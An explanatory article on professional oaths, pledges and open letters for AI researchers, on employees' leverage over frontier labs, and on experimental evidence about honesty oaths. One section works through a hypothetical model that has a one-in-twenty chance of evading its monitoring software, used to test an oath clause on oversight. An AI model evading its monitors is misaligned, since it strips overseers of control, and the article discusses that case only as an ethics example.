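# Oaths, pledges and professional codes for AI researchers and engineers

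## What are these promises, and how could one of them constrain an employer?

Since the 2010s, researchers, professional societies and campaigners have tried to establish a professional ethic for the people who build artificial intelligence. They have drafted oaths, codes of conduct and lists of principles, pledged to refuse certain kinds of work, and written open letters to companies and governments. Thousands of people have signed these texts. Many of them are employees, so someone who promises never to help build a weapon may later have an employer who wants one built.

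Older professions have faced the same conflict. Doctors take oaths descended from the Hippocratic Oath. American engineering societies adopted codes of ethics in the 1910s, after a run of bridge collapses, and states and provinces later began to require licences. A doctor or structural engineer who refuses an instruction as unethical can point to a board that admits people to the profession and can expel them. AI has no such board, and a company may let anyone train a model, so any force a promise has must come from elsewhere. The question is whether these texts have produced norms that practitioners hold as their own, and whether those norms could stop an employer from doing something it wants to do.

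### Five kinds of text

People often use "oath", "pledge" and "open letter" loosely, but the texts differ in who makes the promise, what they promise, to whom, and who, if anyone, enforces the promise.

An oath is a promise that a person makes in their own name, usually aloud at a ceremony, about how they will practise. It is made to the profession and the public, and covers a whole working life. A medical board backs a doctor's oath, but an AI practitioner's oath would depend only on the speaker's conscience and the memory of those who heard it.

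A pledge is narrower. It is a signed promise to do or refuse something specific. The best-known one in AI dates from 2018 and concerns lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack people without a human deciding on each attack. Its signers promised to "neither participate in nor support" making, trading or using them. Turner (2026), in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, counts 5,218 signers. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, signed as an organisation, so an employer made the same promise as some of its staff. Nobody enforces the pledge, but because it concerns a particular act, outsiders can at least argue about whether a signer has kept it.

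A code of ethics is a set of rules of conduct that a professional body issues for its members. The main one in computing comes from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society of computer scientists and programmers. The code gives members duties to the public as well as to employers and clients. The ACM can expel a member who breaks it, but programmers do not need to be members to hold a job.

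Signing a statement of principles commits a person to less than the other promises do. Signers endorse a list of aims without undertaking any particular act, so it is hard to catch anyone breaking it. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020), a survey of the field's political campaigns, reports that several thousand AI researchers signed the Asilomar AI Principles after a conference at Asilomar, California, in January 2017.

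People who sign an open letter mainly ask someone else to act. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies for four commitments, including not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risk. They promised little themselves, except to accept that staff should raise concerns through an anonymous internal and regulatory process first, once an adequate one existed. A company can ignore such a letter, but signers still take a risk. Six of the thirteen withheld their names, including all four who worked at OpenAI at the time.

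Real texts mix these kinds. The weapons pledge also calls on governments to pass laws, as an open letter would. It counts as a pledge because of the sentence in which the signers bind themselves.

| Date | Text | Kind | What its backers promise or ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | ACM Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct | Code of ethics | Members accept rules of professional conduct |
| January 2017 | Asilomar AI Principles | Statement of principles | Signers endorse aims for safe and beneficial AI |
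| 2018 | Revised ACM code | Code of ethics | Members accept an updated set of rules |
| 2018 | Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge | Pledge | Signers will not take part in or support such weapons |
| From 2018 | Proposals for a Hippocratic oath for AI | Oath | Practitioners would swear to practise responsibly |
| June 2024 | *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* | Open letter | Lab staff ask companies to let them speak about risk |
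| February 2026 | "We Will Not Be Divided" | Open letter | Google and OpenAI staff ask their leaders to refuse Pentagon demands |
| April 2026 | Letter to Google's chief executive | Open letter | Google staff ask him to refuse classified AI contracts |
| July 2026 | "Pacing the Frontier" | Open letter | Lab staff ask the US government for ways to slow AI if needed |

The letters of 2026 put pressure on different people. In February the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, to drop its limits on military use. According to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*, the signers of "We Will Not Be Divided" urged their own leaders to keep refusing to let their models be used for domestic mass surveillance or killing without human oversight. Nearly 900 people signed (Fortune, 2026). The July letter asked the US government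 for a way to pace AI and had 1,134 signers, by the count in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). But Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed that letter, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. Anthropic's staff risked little by joining him, so the larger number is poor evidence that staff would defy an employer.

### The position of a frontier-lab employee

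The promises matter most at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A researcher there who refuses a project could lose several things.

Most employees in the United States work "at will", which means that the employer may dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid. Lab staff also receive much of their pay in shares that vest, or become theirs in instalments, commonly over about four years. Someone who leaves in the second year loses the shares that have not yet vested. Even vested shares have not always been safe. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, declined to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids current or former employees from criticising the company. According to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, his refusal put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk.

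Confidentiality terms can still bind employees after they leave. The right-to-warn signers complained that such terms left them free to raise concerns only with the companies that might be failing to deal with them. The complaint persisted in November 2026, when Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, reported growing frustration among DeepMind's London staff at legally binding confidentiality rules. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* covered the same dispute. These terms matter for professional promises because people who resign on principle may not be free to explain in full what the principle was or what led them to resign.

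Many researchers are foreigners whose right to stay in the country depends on their job. Someone on an H-1B, a common US visa for skilled workers, generally has up to sixty days after the job ends to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. The same refusal that loses one researcher a bonus can therefore force a colleague to leave their home.

AI researchers and engineers, however, are hard to replace. Belfield uses a definition from labour economics, in which a side has bargaining power if it can make a breakdown in talks harmful to its opponent while avoiding or withstanding the harm to itself. By that measure, AI staff looked strong in 2020. The labs depended on scarce skills and could not keep running with only a few staff, and Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, had told researchers a year earlier to "vote with their feet". As evidence that staff pressure had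 worked, Belfield cited the 2018 letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon AI contract. Some 3,000 Google employees signed it, and two months later Google announced that it would not renew the contract.

Belfield expected workers' bargaining power to weaken if universities turned out more graduates than the labs could absorb, or if the work shifted from research to implementation, because either change would make people easier to replace. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) also argues that workers have bargaining power, but it relies on Belfield for the point and so adds little new evidence.

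Turner, a research scientist who resigned from Google DeepMind in 2026 over Google's contract with the Pentagon, thinks that the power is real but very unevenly spread. He judged that Google would not care if a hundred random research engineers quit, but might care about losing ten hard-to-replace people, or even one. He spent much of his campaign trying to persuade Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to use his influence. This is one participant's estimate, and it remains untested, because Turner saw no sign that Dean ever threatened to leave over the contract. If he is right, the number of signers is a poor guide to a pledge's influence.

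### Three routes from a promise to an employer's decision

Under the bargaining definition, a promise constrains an employer when it makes going ahead worse for the employer than giving way. It might do this through conscience, peers or institutions.

The simplest constraint is conscience. Individuals who have made a promise refuse the task or leave, and the employer loses their work. This takes no organisation and no one else's permission, but the employer can usually give the task to a colleague with fewer scruples. Belfield cites a survey of British technology workers in which 16% of those in AI had left a company over products they felt might harm society, against 5% of technology workers overall. The sample was small, and the answers depend on what people chose to report about their motives. If the figure is roughly right, resignations on principle are fairly common, but because people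 leave one at a time, most resignations probably don't force the employer to reconsider anything.

A promise can also work through peers. Once enough colleagues and recruits expect engineers to refuse work that breaks the promise, an engineer who does it loses standing and a company that pursues it has trouble hiring. In April 2018 some fifty researchers pledged to boycott all collaboration with KAIST, a South Korean technical university, because they believed one of its centres was developing autonomous weapons with an arms company. KAIST soon clarified that it would not work on such weapons.

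This route depends on what game theorists call common knowledge, meaning that each person knows where the others stand and knows that the others know it too. "We Will Not Be Divided" argued that the government's strategy of dividing the companies "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in Reece, 2026). John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a similar reason for signing the July letter, writing that it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination (quoted in ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, 2026).

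However, a signature only shows what someone intends on the day they sign. Turner describes how an employer could break up a group of senior staff who had agreed to resign together. The employer offers the most senior of them retention bonuses of, say, $15 million, and a few accept. The rest can no longer tell how committed anyone is, and each concludes that leaving alone would achieve nothing, so nobody leaves.

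A law, a contract or a licence could protect an employee who refuses to do something, whether or not colleagues follow, and even if the company could easily replace that person. Under licensing, only people admitted by a professional board may do certain work, and the board can also expel them. Frontier-lab staff have no such system, and some have tried to get protection by contract instead. Fortune (2026) reported in May that DeepMind employees seeking a union wanted an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse to contribute to projects on moral grounds. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reported that, as of 1 December 2026, a vote was approaching on whether the union could negotiate for 1,200 London staff. If the union won, it would still have to get the right to refuse into an agreement.

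### Four tests of an internalised norm

An internalised norm is a rule that a person follows because they think it right, even when nobody enforces it and following it requires sacrifice. When following a norm requires no sacrifice, observers can't tell whether someone has internalised it. For example, a researcher at a company with no weapons work will keep a pledge not to build weapons whether or not they believe in it.

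The first test is whether anyone who refused or left suffered a real loss of pay, shares, position or legal status. Resignation alone does not meet this test because, as Turner observes, people who leave one top lab usually join another, often with a large bonus. Turner's own departure meets the test, since he had turned down an approach from OpenAI and had no new job when he published his account.

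Unless departing employees cite a pledge as their reason for leaving, outsiders can't tell whether they kept a promise or made an ordinary career move. Jeff Dean signed the weapons pledge in 2018, stayed when Google signed its Pentagon contract in April 2026, and had left to found a company by early August. In a later note to his essay, Turner credits Dean with having honoured the pledge, but concedes that no public information connects the departure with the contract. Dean said he and his co-founders wanted the fun and freedom of a startup. Silence about a pledge is only weak evidence against a norm, though, because departing staff may have signed agreements that limit what they can say.

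The third test is whether the promise held after the employer reversed its policy. Google's principles ruled out AI for weapons from 2018 until February 2025, when the company removed the prohibition. Until then, a DeepMind researcher who avoided weapons work might have been keeping a personal pledge or just following company rules. The two could be distinguished only after the reversal.

The final test is whether the employer changed course. It measures the norm's effect on the company, while the other tests measure the person's conviction. Someone can hold a rule sincerely, sacrifice a lot for it and change nothing. A company can also change course for reasons unrelated to anyone's pledge, and it does not always give the real reason. In February 2026 Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. It officially blamed a lack of "resourcing",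 but Turner quotes a Bloomberg News report on internal records showing that an ethics review came first. Neither explanation mentions an employee's pledge.

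## What would an AI practitioner swear to, and where did the idea come from?

The idea of an oath for AI practitioners grew out of an older argument about weapons. In *The Moral Responsibility of the Scientist* (1969), first given as a talk in Vienna in 1968, the philosopher Karl Popper argued that pure scientists had only one duty beyond everyone else's, to search for the truth, until the atomic bomb changed that. He proposed that science students make a promise like the Hippocratic Oath. They would promise to further the growth of knowledge, to respect their teachers and fellow scientists, and to put loyalty to humanity above both. Popper wanted students to take it because the Greek original was for apprentices entering training.

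Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the wartime atomic bomb project, took up the idea when he accepted the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. He later backed a pledge by the Student Pugwash Group, a student organisation concerned with the social effects of science. Its signers promise not to use their education "for any purpose intended to harm human beings or the environment". Rotblat said that thousands of young scientists had signed, according to Times Higher Education. The promise is fairly easy to keep because it covers only intended harm. It rules out designing a nerve gas, but a researcher would not break it by building an AI system that accidentally caused a disaster.

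The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) counted sixteen oaths that people had proposed for scientists or engineers during the twentieth century, most of them after 1970. Their backers found famous supporters more easily than numerous ones. A British campaign of the late 1980s began with nineteen signers, three of them Nobel laureates, as The Scientist's *Scientists Urged to Sign Ethics Oath* reported. In operations research, which uses mathematics to plan things like logistics, a researcher named Brans proposed an "Oath of Prometheus" in 2002. Only 75 researchers had signed it by 2009, according to Müller, Chiodo and Franklin (2021), in *A Hippocratic Oath for mathematicians?*

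Regan reported in *'Do no harm,' scientists are told* that some early campaigners hoped that if universities put an oath into their graduation ceremonies, professional associations might be able to press employers on behalf of those who had sworn it. One campaigner, Albery, also described a fund through which donors would pay for alternative institutes to hire "refugee" scientists who had lost their jobs over the oath. The fund would have made it less risky to refuse work that broke the oath, which almost none of the later AI proposals are designed to do.

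### Rings and pins

Engineers have had more success with ceremonies. Since 1925 graduating engineers in Canada have taken an obligation that Rudyard Kipling wrote for them, and they wear an iron ring on the little finger of the working hand as a reminder. The Order of the Engineer brought a similar ceremony to the United States in 1970, with a stainless steel ring. Its initiates, including graduates of UCLA's engineering school, promise to take part in "none but honest enterprises" (UCLA Samueli, 2026). Nearly 350 graduating engineers chose to take the same obligation in May, according to Boston University's *In Order of the Engineer ceremony, graduating seniors contemplate profession's perils* (2026). The Order holds no meetings after the initiation, so members have no colleagues in the Order to turn to when an employer asks for something dishonest.

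Some computing departments have copied the format. Seventeen academics and industry representatives set up *The Pledge of the Computing Professional* in 2009 because computing had no rite of passage. It is called a pledge but is an oath, because graduates make a lifelong promise at a ceremony. In the version on Cleveland State University's *Pledge of the Computing Professional* page, they promise to use their skills for the public good and to be honest about their limitations. The founders deliberately left it to other organisations to define and enforce ethics. *UAlbany's CNSE Celebrates Graduating Engineers and Computer Scientists* (McMains, 2026) describes computer science graduates at the University at Albany reciting an oath in May 2026 and professors attaching pins to their gowns.

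Khoury College, the computing school of Northeastern University in Boston, introduces its oath to students when they enrol, and all graduates read it aloud when they finish. They promise to protect the dignity of users, respect privacy and guard against threats to health and safety. Some will go on to build AI, but they make no promises specific to AI or about refusing work.

### From the medical oath to an AI oath

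AI versions of the oath began with Microsoft. In January 2018 the company published *The Future Computed*, a book on AI and society with a foreword by two of its executives (Smith and Shum, 2018). GeekWire quoted their suggestion of a Hippocratic Oath for coders, to which they added only, "That could make sense." Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, later went further. In Microsoft's *Technology, ethics and the law*, he called for an oath under which designers would ensure that AI does no harm, and he reported that students around the world were drafting versions. He wanted coders to take the oath but did not propose that Microsoft let them refuse its orders.

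Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, a research laboratory in Seattle, read the book and wrote an oath for AI practitioners two months later. He adapted the medical oath that Louis Lasagna wrote in 1964, which about a third of US medical schools use. Lasagna's reminder that doctors treat "a sick human being" and not "a fever chart" became a reminder that AI practitioners deal with people and not "mere zeros and ones", and that their software may affect someone's freedom, family or economic stability. Etzioni kept the promise to prevent harm and the warning against playing God, and suggested that universities require students to recite the oath before graduating, according to VentureBeat's *For the sake of us all, AI practitioners need a Hippocratic oath* (2018). Much of the oath concerns attitude, and a practitioner can remember the people behind the data and still do whatever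 the employer wants.

Abbas, Senges and Howard (2018), in *A Hippocratic Oath for Technologists*, wrote a creed that borrows less from medicine. Technologists would promise to work out the ethical implications of a technology for everyone it affects, tell the truth about what it can and cannot do, and act responsibly in morally difficult situations. They also proposed discussing the oath with technology firms and their personnel departments, so that employees who wanted to keep it would have support. This is sensible, but it relies on the goodwill of the employer whom the oath might have to restrain.

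In 2019 the mathematician Hannah Fry called for an oath for mathematicians and data scientists. Her complaint was mostly about how ethics is taught, and an oath would be one sign that the teaching had changed. She argued that medical students learn ethics from their first day, while in mathematics it is "a bolt-on at best". The Conversation's *A Hippocratic Oath for data science?* quoted this remark in reply to her.

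Later drafts contained more specific promises. *Do we need a Hippocratic Oath for artificial intelligence scientists?* (Siafakas, 2021) includes the full text of an oath that bans work on lethal weapons. *The Oath of Researchers and Developers* (Gams, 2025) has seven clauses for researchers in every field, with examples of how to apply them. *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here's What It Should Say* (Suskind, 2025) proposes a "Hinton Oath", named after Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who has warned that people could lose control of it. The Oxford Collaboration on Theology and Artificial Intelligence (OCTAI), a group of theologians, engineers and philosophers, drafted an Oxford Oath that practitioners can take in a religious or a secular form. OCTAI's *Oxford Oath and open letter text* pairs it with an open letter that serves as a preamble.

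Few of these authors build AI. Gams is a researcher at a Slovenian institute that works on it, but Siafakas is a professor of thoracic medicine and Suskind is a surgeon who thought of her oath at her son's white coat ceremony. She offers it as a starting place for people who understand the field better than she does. Practitioners were more involved in the Oxford project. According to OCTAI's *Methodology*, interest from engineers in industry prompted it, and people from industry helped revise the draft. However, a group of Christian academics did the first work.

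| Oath | Harm | Honesty | Human control | Refusal | Duty to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khoury College | Guard against threats to health and safety | Improve public understanding of computing | None | None | None |
| Siafakas | Weigh the consequences for humankind before acting | Declare conflicts of interest; no "fake AI" | Share knowledge to make AI safe | No work on lethal weapons | Take all necessary steps to prevent misconduct |
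| Gams | Assess the effects on society and minimise harm | Report findings openly and correct mistakes | Take precautions against a system going astray | No autonomous weapons for use on people | Address a colleague's unethical work |
| Suskind | Improve human life; ask who bears the risks | Be open about training data | No tools beyond oversight, control or reversal | No systems that deceive or manipulate | None |
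| OCTAI | Build with restraint and for the common good | Describe one's own work honestly | Make one's work "governable" | None | None |

Gams covers control, weapons and colleagues' misconduct in his commentary and examples, while the clauses themselves are more general. These texts are weakest on the duty to report. Siafakas's oath has scientists swear to prevent misconduct even if their lives are in danger, but it does not name anyone they should tell. In the right-to-warn letter, by contrast, lab employees focused on reporting risks and did not promise to refuse any work.

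### Working through one clause

Engineers who take Suskind's oath promise not to create tools that "cannot be overseen, controlled, or reversed". Of the promises in these oaths, this one applies most directly to a frontier lab's work. Suppose an engineer has taken the oath, and a manager tells them to help train a new model. After testing a smaller version, the lab still sees, say, a one-in-twenty chance that the full model could evade its monitoring software. Does the oath allow the engineer to do the work?

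In ordinary English, a tool that "cannot be overseen, controlled, or reversed" fails on all three counts, so the engineer could help build a model that nobody can control, as long as somebody can watch it. Suskind more plausibly meant that failing on any one count is enough, but that makes the clause very broad. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, cannot get the copies back once people have downloaded them. Engineers would therefore have to refuse to build any model their employer planned to release this way, even a harmless one.

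The word "cannot" is also hard to apply to a model with a one-in-twenty chance of escaping its monitors, because people would probably be able to oversee it. If engineers need to refuse only when someone has shown that a model is uncontrollable, this engineer may go ahead, and so may nearly everyone else, because nobody can show that before training. If they must refuse until someone has shown that the model is controllable, this engineer has to decline. Another of Suskind's promises, to err on the side of human agency when uncertain about harm, favours the stricter reading but does not settle how much evidence would be enough. No test can rule out escape entirely, so the engineer would still have to decide whether a one-in-a-thousand chance was acceptable.

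It is also unclear who "creates" a model that hundreds of people work on. The promise binds hardly anyone if only those who start the training run count as creators. But if every contributor counts, it binds the person who cleans the data and perhaps even the person who builds the monitoring software, whose refusal to work would make the model more dangerous.

On the strictest workable reading, the engineer would ask to see the evidence on control, press for better monitoring or a smaller run, and decline the work if the managers went ahead anyway. The managers could then have someone who had never sworn the oath train the model. Suskind includes no duty to report, so the engineer could keep the oath without telling the board, a regulator or even the colleague who took over.

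Engineers who had taken one of the other oaths might act quite differently. Gams, discussing a very similar case, accepts that a new AI system carries a slight chance of going astray, and concludes that its developers must take precautions, not that they must stop. Under the Oxford Oath, engineers promise to make their own work governable, which they could do by staying on the project and improving the monitoring. So only one of the three oaths would clearly give an engineer a reason to refuse the instruction.

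### Objections to an oath

A doctor's oath protects the patient, but Müller and colleagues point out that an engineer has no single equivalent of a patient. Someone who works on a search engine affects its users, the companies that buy advertising, the people who see the advertisements and the employer, and what is good for one may be bad for another. The engineer never meets most of these people, so cannot ask what they want or notice when something has gone wrong.

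Müller and colleagues also supply much of the reply. Other professions have the same difficulty and have still written down duties to the public. The Royal Statistical Society tells its members that obligations to an employer can never override the public good. Courts recognise duties to strangers too. In a 1916 American case, the court held Buick responsible for injuries to a driver whose car's wooden wheel had collapsed, even though he had bought the car from a dealer. This reply seems right for the gravest dangers, such as a model escaping human control, which users, advertisers and bystanders all have an interest in preventing. It helps less with an ordinary product, where an engineer who has promised to serve the public still has to decide which members of the public come first.

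Another worry is that nobody can foresee how people will use a general-purpose tool. Chiodo (2026), in *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics*, notes that few people had thought about the role of mathematics in targeted political advertising before the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a firm that used the personal data of millions of Facebook users. An engineer can hardly promise to prevent harms that nobody has imagined. The law offers a way round this by limiting the duty of care to harm that someone could reasonably have foreseen, though failing to look is no excuse. Suskind's control clause, whatever its other faults, largely avoids the problem, because an engineer doesn't need to know how people will use a model to test whether they can stop it.

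The objection that executives, not engineers, make the decisions is harder to answer. Cathy O'Neil, who wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016), a book on harmful algorithms, supports an oath for data scientists but thinks it is not enough, because "data scientists are not corporations". In *Do scientists need an AI Hippocratic oath?* (D'Agostino, 2022), John Nosta, a member of Google Health's advisory board, said that an oath felt like a "feel good" tactic and that societies learned to manage fire through law and insurance.

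Defenders reply that an oath gives employees something to cite. Siafakas hopes it would protect scientists from malicious employers, and the biologist John Sulston made a similar argument in 2001 about employers who would rather their scientists were less than frank. But neither explains what would stop an employer from dismissing an employee who cites the oath. Siafakas suggests that oath-breakers could lose the right to work in AI, which would give employees a strong excuse for refusing an order. But somebody would need the legal power to take that right away, which would make this a proposal for licensing. Chinmayi Sharma's *AI's Hippocratic Oath* also proposes licensing, despite its title.

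Critics have also feared that people could use an oath to suppress legitimate research. Opponents raised this concern at a AAAS meeting in 2000, when stem cell research was an obvious target. Participants agreed to tolerate those drafting oaths but concluded that an oath posed "very serious risks for the scientific community". According to Lerch, eminent scientists recoiled from the idea because they remembered the 1950s, when American institutions used loyalty oaths to purge academics with socialist views.

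Gams's text shows that this fear is reasonable. Those who swear his oath promise to support only researchers who follow it, and to insist on "detaching" the others from scientific ranks and, in extreme cases, from all positions. He proposes this to defend science against falsehood and ideology. Yet his examples include disputes about sex and gender, and he asks whether an editor who mocked voters after an American election can truly advocate for objective science. A university that adopted the clause would have to decide which opinions break the oath, and the people deciding could use the clause against their opponents.

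The usual reply is that an oath should be voluntary, with no penalty for declining or breaking it. That removes most of the danger to research, but also most of the pressure on an employer. A group that can drive people out of the field for breaking an oath might make a company more cautious, but it could also drive people out for studying subjects it disapproves of. Most of these oaths avoid the choice by leaving out enforcement.

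People who want an oath also disagree about how many there should be. Siafakas told D'Agostino that a single universal oath would be much better than a variety, while the venture capitalist Spiros Margaris preferred to allow as many as people come up with. At one AAAS meeting, the ethicist Vivian Weil reported collecting 101 codes of ethics, existing or proposed, from groups of scientists and engineers. An engineer facing a manager can invoke an oath much more easily if every colleague has sworn the same one than if it is one of a hundred.

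### Who has sworn an AI oath?

AI-specific oaths have been published, but no university, company or professional society appears to administer one to the people who build AI.

Several existing oaths come close to one for AI practitioners. Graduates of Khoury College and the University at Albany recite oaths that cover computing in general. Mayo Clinic Platform (2023), part of an American hospital group, described a "Digital Hippocratic Oath" as a set of principles for technology professionals in health care. Students at campuses across India signed an "AI Student Oath", according to The Hans India's *Students sign oath for responsible use of artificial intelligence*. They promised to use AI fairly and with respect for privacy, so the oath binds users of AI rather than its developers.

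The Oxford Oath is the most likely to change this. OCTAI held a workshop on it in September 2025 and plans to let people take it formally once the text is final. It has meanwhile opened the companion letter for signature, and the *Oxford Open Letter on AI* lists 97 confirmed signers, who have endorsed the letter but not yet sworn anything. They promise to "exercise wisdom in giving voice to conscience" when conscience conflicts with the demands of their profession, and they acknowledge that people vary widely in their power to speak out. That accurately describes an employee's position, but it also means that signers can keep quiet without breaking their word if they judge it wiser to do so.

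## Do oaths change what people do?

Researchers do not appear to have tested an oath for AI practitioners, and a test would be difficult because so few people have sworn one. The evidence comes from other fields. Psychologists and economists have tested honesty oaths in games where players can earn more by lying, and other researchers have studied bankers and doctors who swore an oath when they entered their profession.

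### Honesty oaths in experiments

In the largest experiment, *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, Nature Human Behaviour, 2025) compared 21 oaths among 21,506 people in Britain and the United States. A 2024 preprint, *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good*, described the design. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the oaths or to no oath. Participants sorted numbers into odd and even on a website, earning more the faster they worked. They then reported their earnings and paid a 35% "tax" on that amount to the Red Cross. They could keep more money by underreporting and would not be punished for it, but the researchers knew how much they had earned.

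People who took no oath declared 82.3% of their income on average, and people who took one declared 86.2%. Researchers often express such a difference as *d*, the gap between two groups divided by the spread of results within them. By convention a *d* of 0.2 counts as small, and here it was 0.09. However, more than two thirds of people reported honestly without any oath, so the average hides a larger change in a minority. It also hides differences between the wordings, some of which did much better than others:

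| Oath | Share of income declared | People who under-reported |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 31.3% |
| Plain: "I hereby declare that I will provide honest information in this study" | 85.0% | 27.5% |
| Plain, but promising honesty about "my final income from the sorting task" | 89.7% | 18.5% |
| Plain, plus a statement that misreporting is forbidden | 89.4% | 21.5% |
| Plain, plus a statement that dishonest reporting is fraudulent | 88.2% | 22.2% |
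| Plain, plus a statement that most people think honest reporting is right | 87.0% | 24.3% |
| Plain, opening with "I am an honest person" | 84.7% | 27.8% |
| Plain, but sworn "upon my honor" | 84.5% | 28.1% |
| Plain, opening with a wish to earn fellow citizens' trust | 82.7% | 28.8% |

The most effective oath named the exact act that people might lie about. About thirteen in every hundred people who took it told the truth when they would otherwise have lied. Appeals to honour, character and trust did little, although professional oaths tend to include them. Shaul Shalvi, a behavioural economist who was not involved in the research, concluded that "subtle hints are not sufficient", according to Scientific American's *Making a Pledge Can Encourage Honest Behavior*.

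The evidence that an oath can help is firmer than the evidence about which words to use. After a correction for the number of comparisons, ten of the 21 oaths clearly beat having no oath, by an estimated 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, but no wording clearly beat the plain oath. The people who had proposed and chosen the oaths were also poor at predicting which would work best (their predictions had a correlation of only 0.07 with the results), so an expert's feeling that a phrase is powerful is weak evidence that it works.

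Other experiments have found similar or somewhat larger effects. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* (Zickfeld, Scigala and colleagues, 2023) found across seven studies that an oath reduced lying by a *d* of 0.13. A review of 124 earlier results put the average effect at 0.27, but this fell to as little as 0.14 after correcting for journals' tendency to publish successful results.

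The effects can also be narrow. Jacquemet, James and colleagues (2021), in *Do truth-telling oaths improve honesty in crowd-working?*, paid online workers to flip coins and report the number of heads. An oath to tell the truth cut the share who told big lies by about 27%, but just as many workers skipped the flipping, which the oath didn't cover. In *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, an oath reduced the share of dishonest messages between players from 56% to 41%. It worked much better against lies that hurt the other player than against lies that benefited both. People under oath may find it easier to lie if they can tell themselves that nobody suffers.

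Outside the laboratory, the results are mixed. *Honesty pledges* (Peer, Mazar and colleagues, 2023) describes a US government trial that added a promise of accuracy to the top of a form on which vendors reported their sales. The median vendor reported $445 more, and the government collected an extra $1.59 million in fees in one quarter. Britain's tax authority credited a similar declaration with £200 million in extra revenue over a year, but that declaration also warned of fines and prosecution, so the promise may not have caused the increase. A pledge on Guatemalan tax forms had no effect. In one study of an exam, students who signed a pledge seem to have cheated more, perhaps because being asked to sign made them think cheating was common.

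### Signing at the top

The best-known finding in this field rested partly on fabricated data. Shu, Mazar and colleagues (2012), in *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient and Decreases Dishonest Self-reports*, proposed moving the signature on tax and insurance forms from the end, where it usually goes, to the top. They argued that people who signed first would be more honest because they would have honesty in mind as they filled in the figures.

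The results looked strong. The first laboratory experiment had 101 participants, and 79% of those who signed at the bottom of a form exaggerated how many puzzles they had solved, against 37% of those who signed at the top. A second experiment, with 60 participants, found an effect in the same direction. The third used the records of 13,488 car insurance customers, who had a reason to understate their mileage. Those who signed at the top reported driving about 10% further. Governments spent time and money putting the idea into practice.

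Three researchers, one of whom had co-written the 2012 paper, tried to build on its finding and could not reproduce it, so they asked the other co-authors to join them in repeating the first experiment. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reported six experiments with 5,794 people. One repeated the original puzzle experiment with 1,235 participants and found an effect of almost exactly zero on the amount of exaggeration, compared with a *d* of 1.05 in the original. The team also noticed an oddity in the insurance data, where the two groups' odometer readings had differed by about 15,000 miles before anyone signed the form.

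The team had posted its data, and in August 2021 Data Colada, a blog by three behavioural scientists, used them to show evidence that someone had fabricated the insurance figures. Real drivers' mileages bunch around a typical value, but these were spread evenly from zero to 50,000 miles, with none higher. Half the records were near copies of the other half, in a different font. The journal retracted the paper on 13 September, according to Many Co-Authors (2023), a website where researchers account for the data in joint papers.

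Data Colada could not tell from the file who had fabricated the data. In a reply quoted in *A scandal in Tedhemia* (2021), Dan Ariely, the only author who had dealt with the insurance company, agreed that the data were fraudulent but said the company had collected and prepared them. Data Colada's bloggers, Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson, later presented evidence in *Data Falsificada (Part 1)* (2023) that a different person had tampered with the first laboratory experiment. They wrote that Francesca Gino, then a professor at Harvard Business School, was the only author involved in collecting and analysing its data.

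Gino denies the allegations against her, which cover at least four studies. Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025, and in November 2026 a federal judge ruled for the university on all eight claims in her lawsuit (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial*). She has asked him to reconsider one claim, for breach of contract (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026, *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*).

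Kristal and colleagues tested only where the signature goes and explicitly made no claim about oaths in general, so none of this proves that oaths don't work. But the 2012 paper's history is a good reason to distrust small studies with enormous effects, and to ask who handled the data. Ariely and Nina Mazar, who both co-wrote that paper, also helped write *Honesty pledges* and the large trial of 21 oaths. Zickfeld alone managed and analysed the trial's data, and his team registered its plans in advance and posted every dataset, so the trial deserves much more trust than the 2012 paper did.

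### Bankers and doctors

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Netherlands began requiring bankers to swear an oath of integrity, starting with senior executives in 2013 and extending to all bank employees in 2015. Bankers who break the oath can face disciplinary proceedings, whereas the AI oaths carry no sanctions. DutchNews' *Bankers must uphold oath of integrity, says finance minister* (2016) reports that two Dutch academics surveyed 800 bankers and found that two thirds of those who had sworn the oath did not feel bound by it. One of the academics, Tom Loonen, thought that bankers had no idea what they were agreeing to. People who swear an oath because they need the job may not feel bound by it, and AI practitioners who volunteered for one might take it more seriously.

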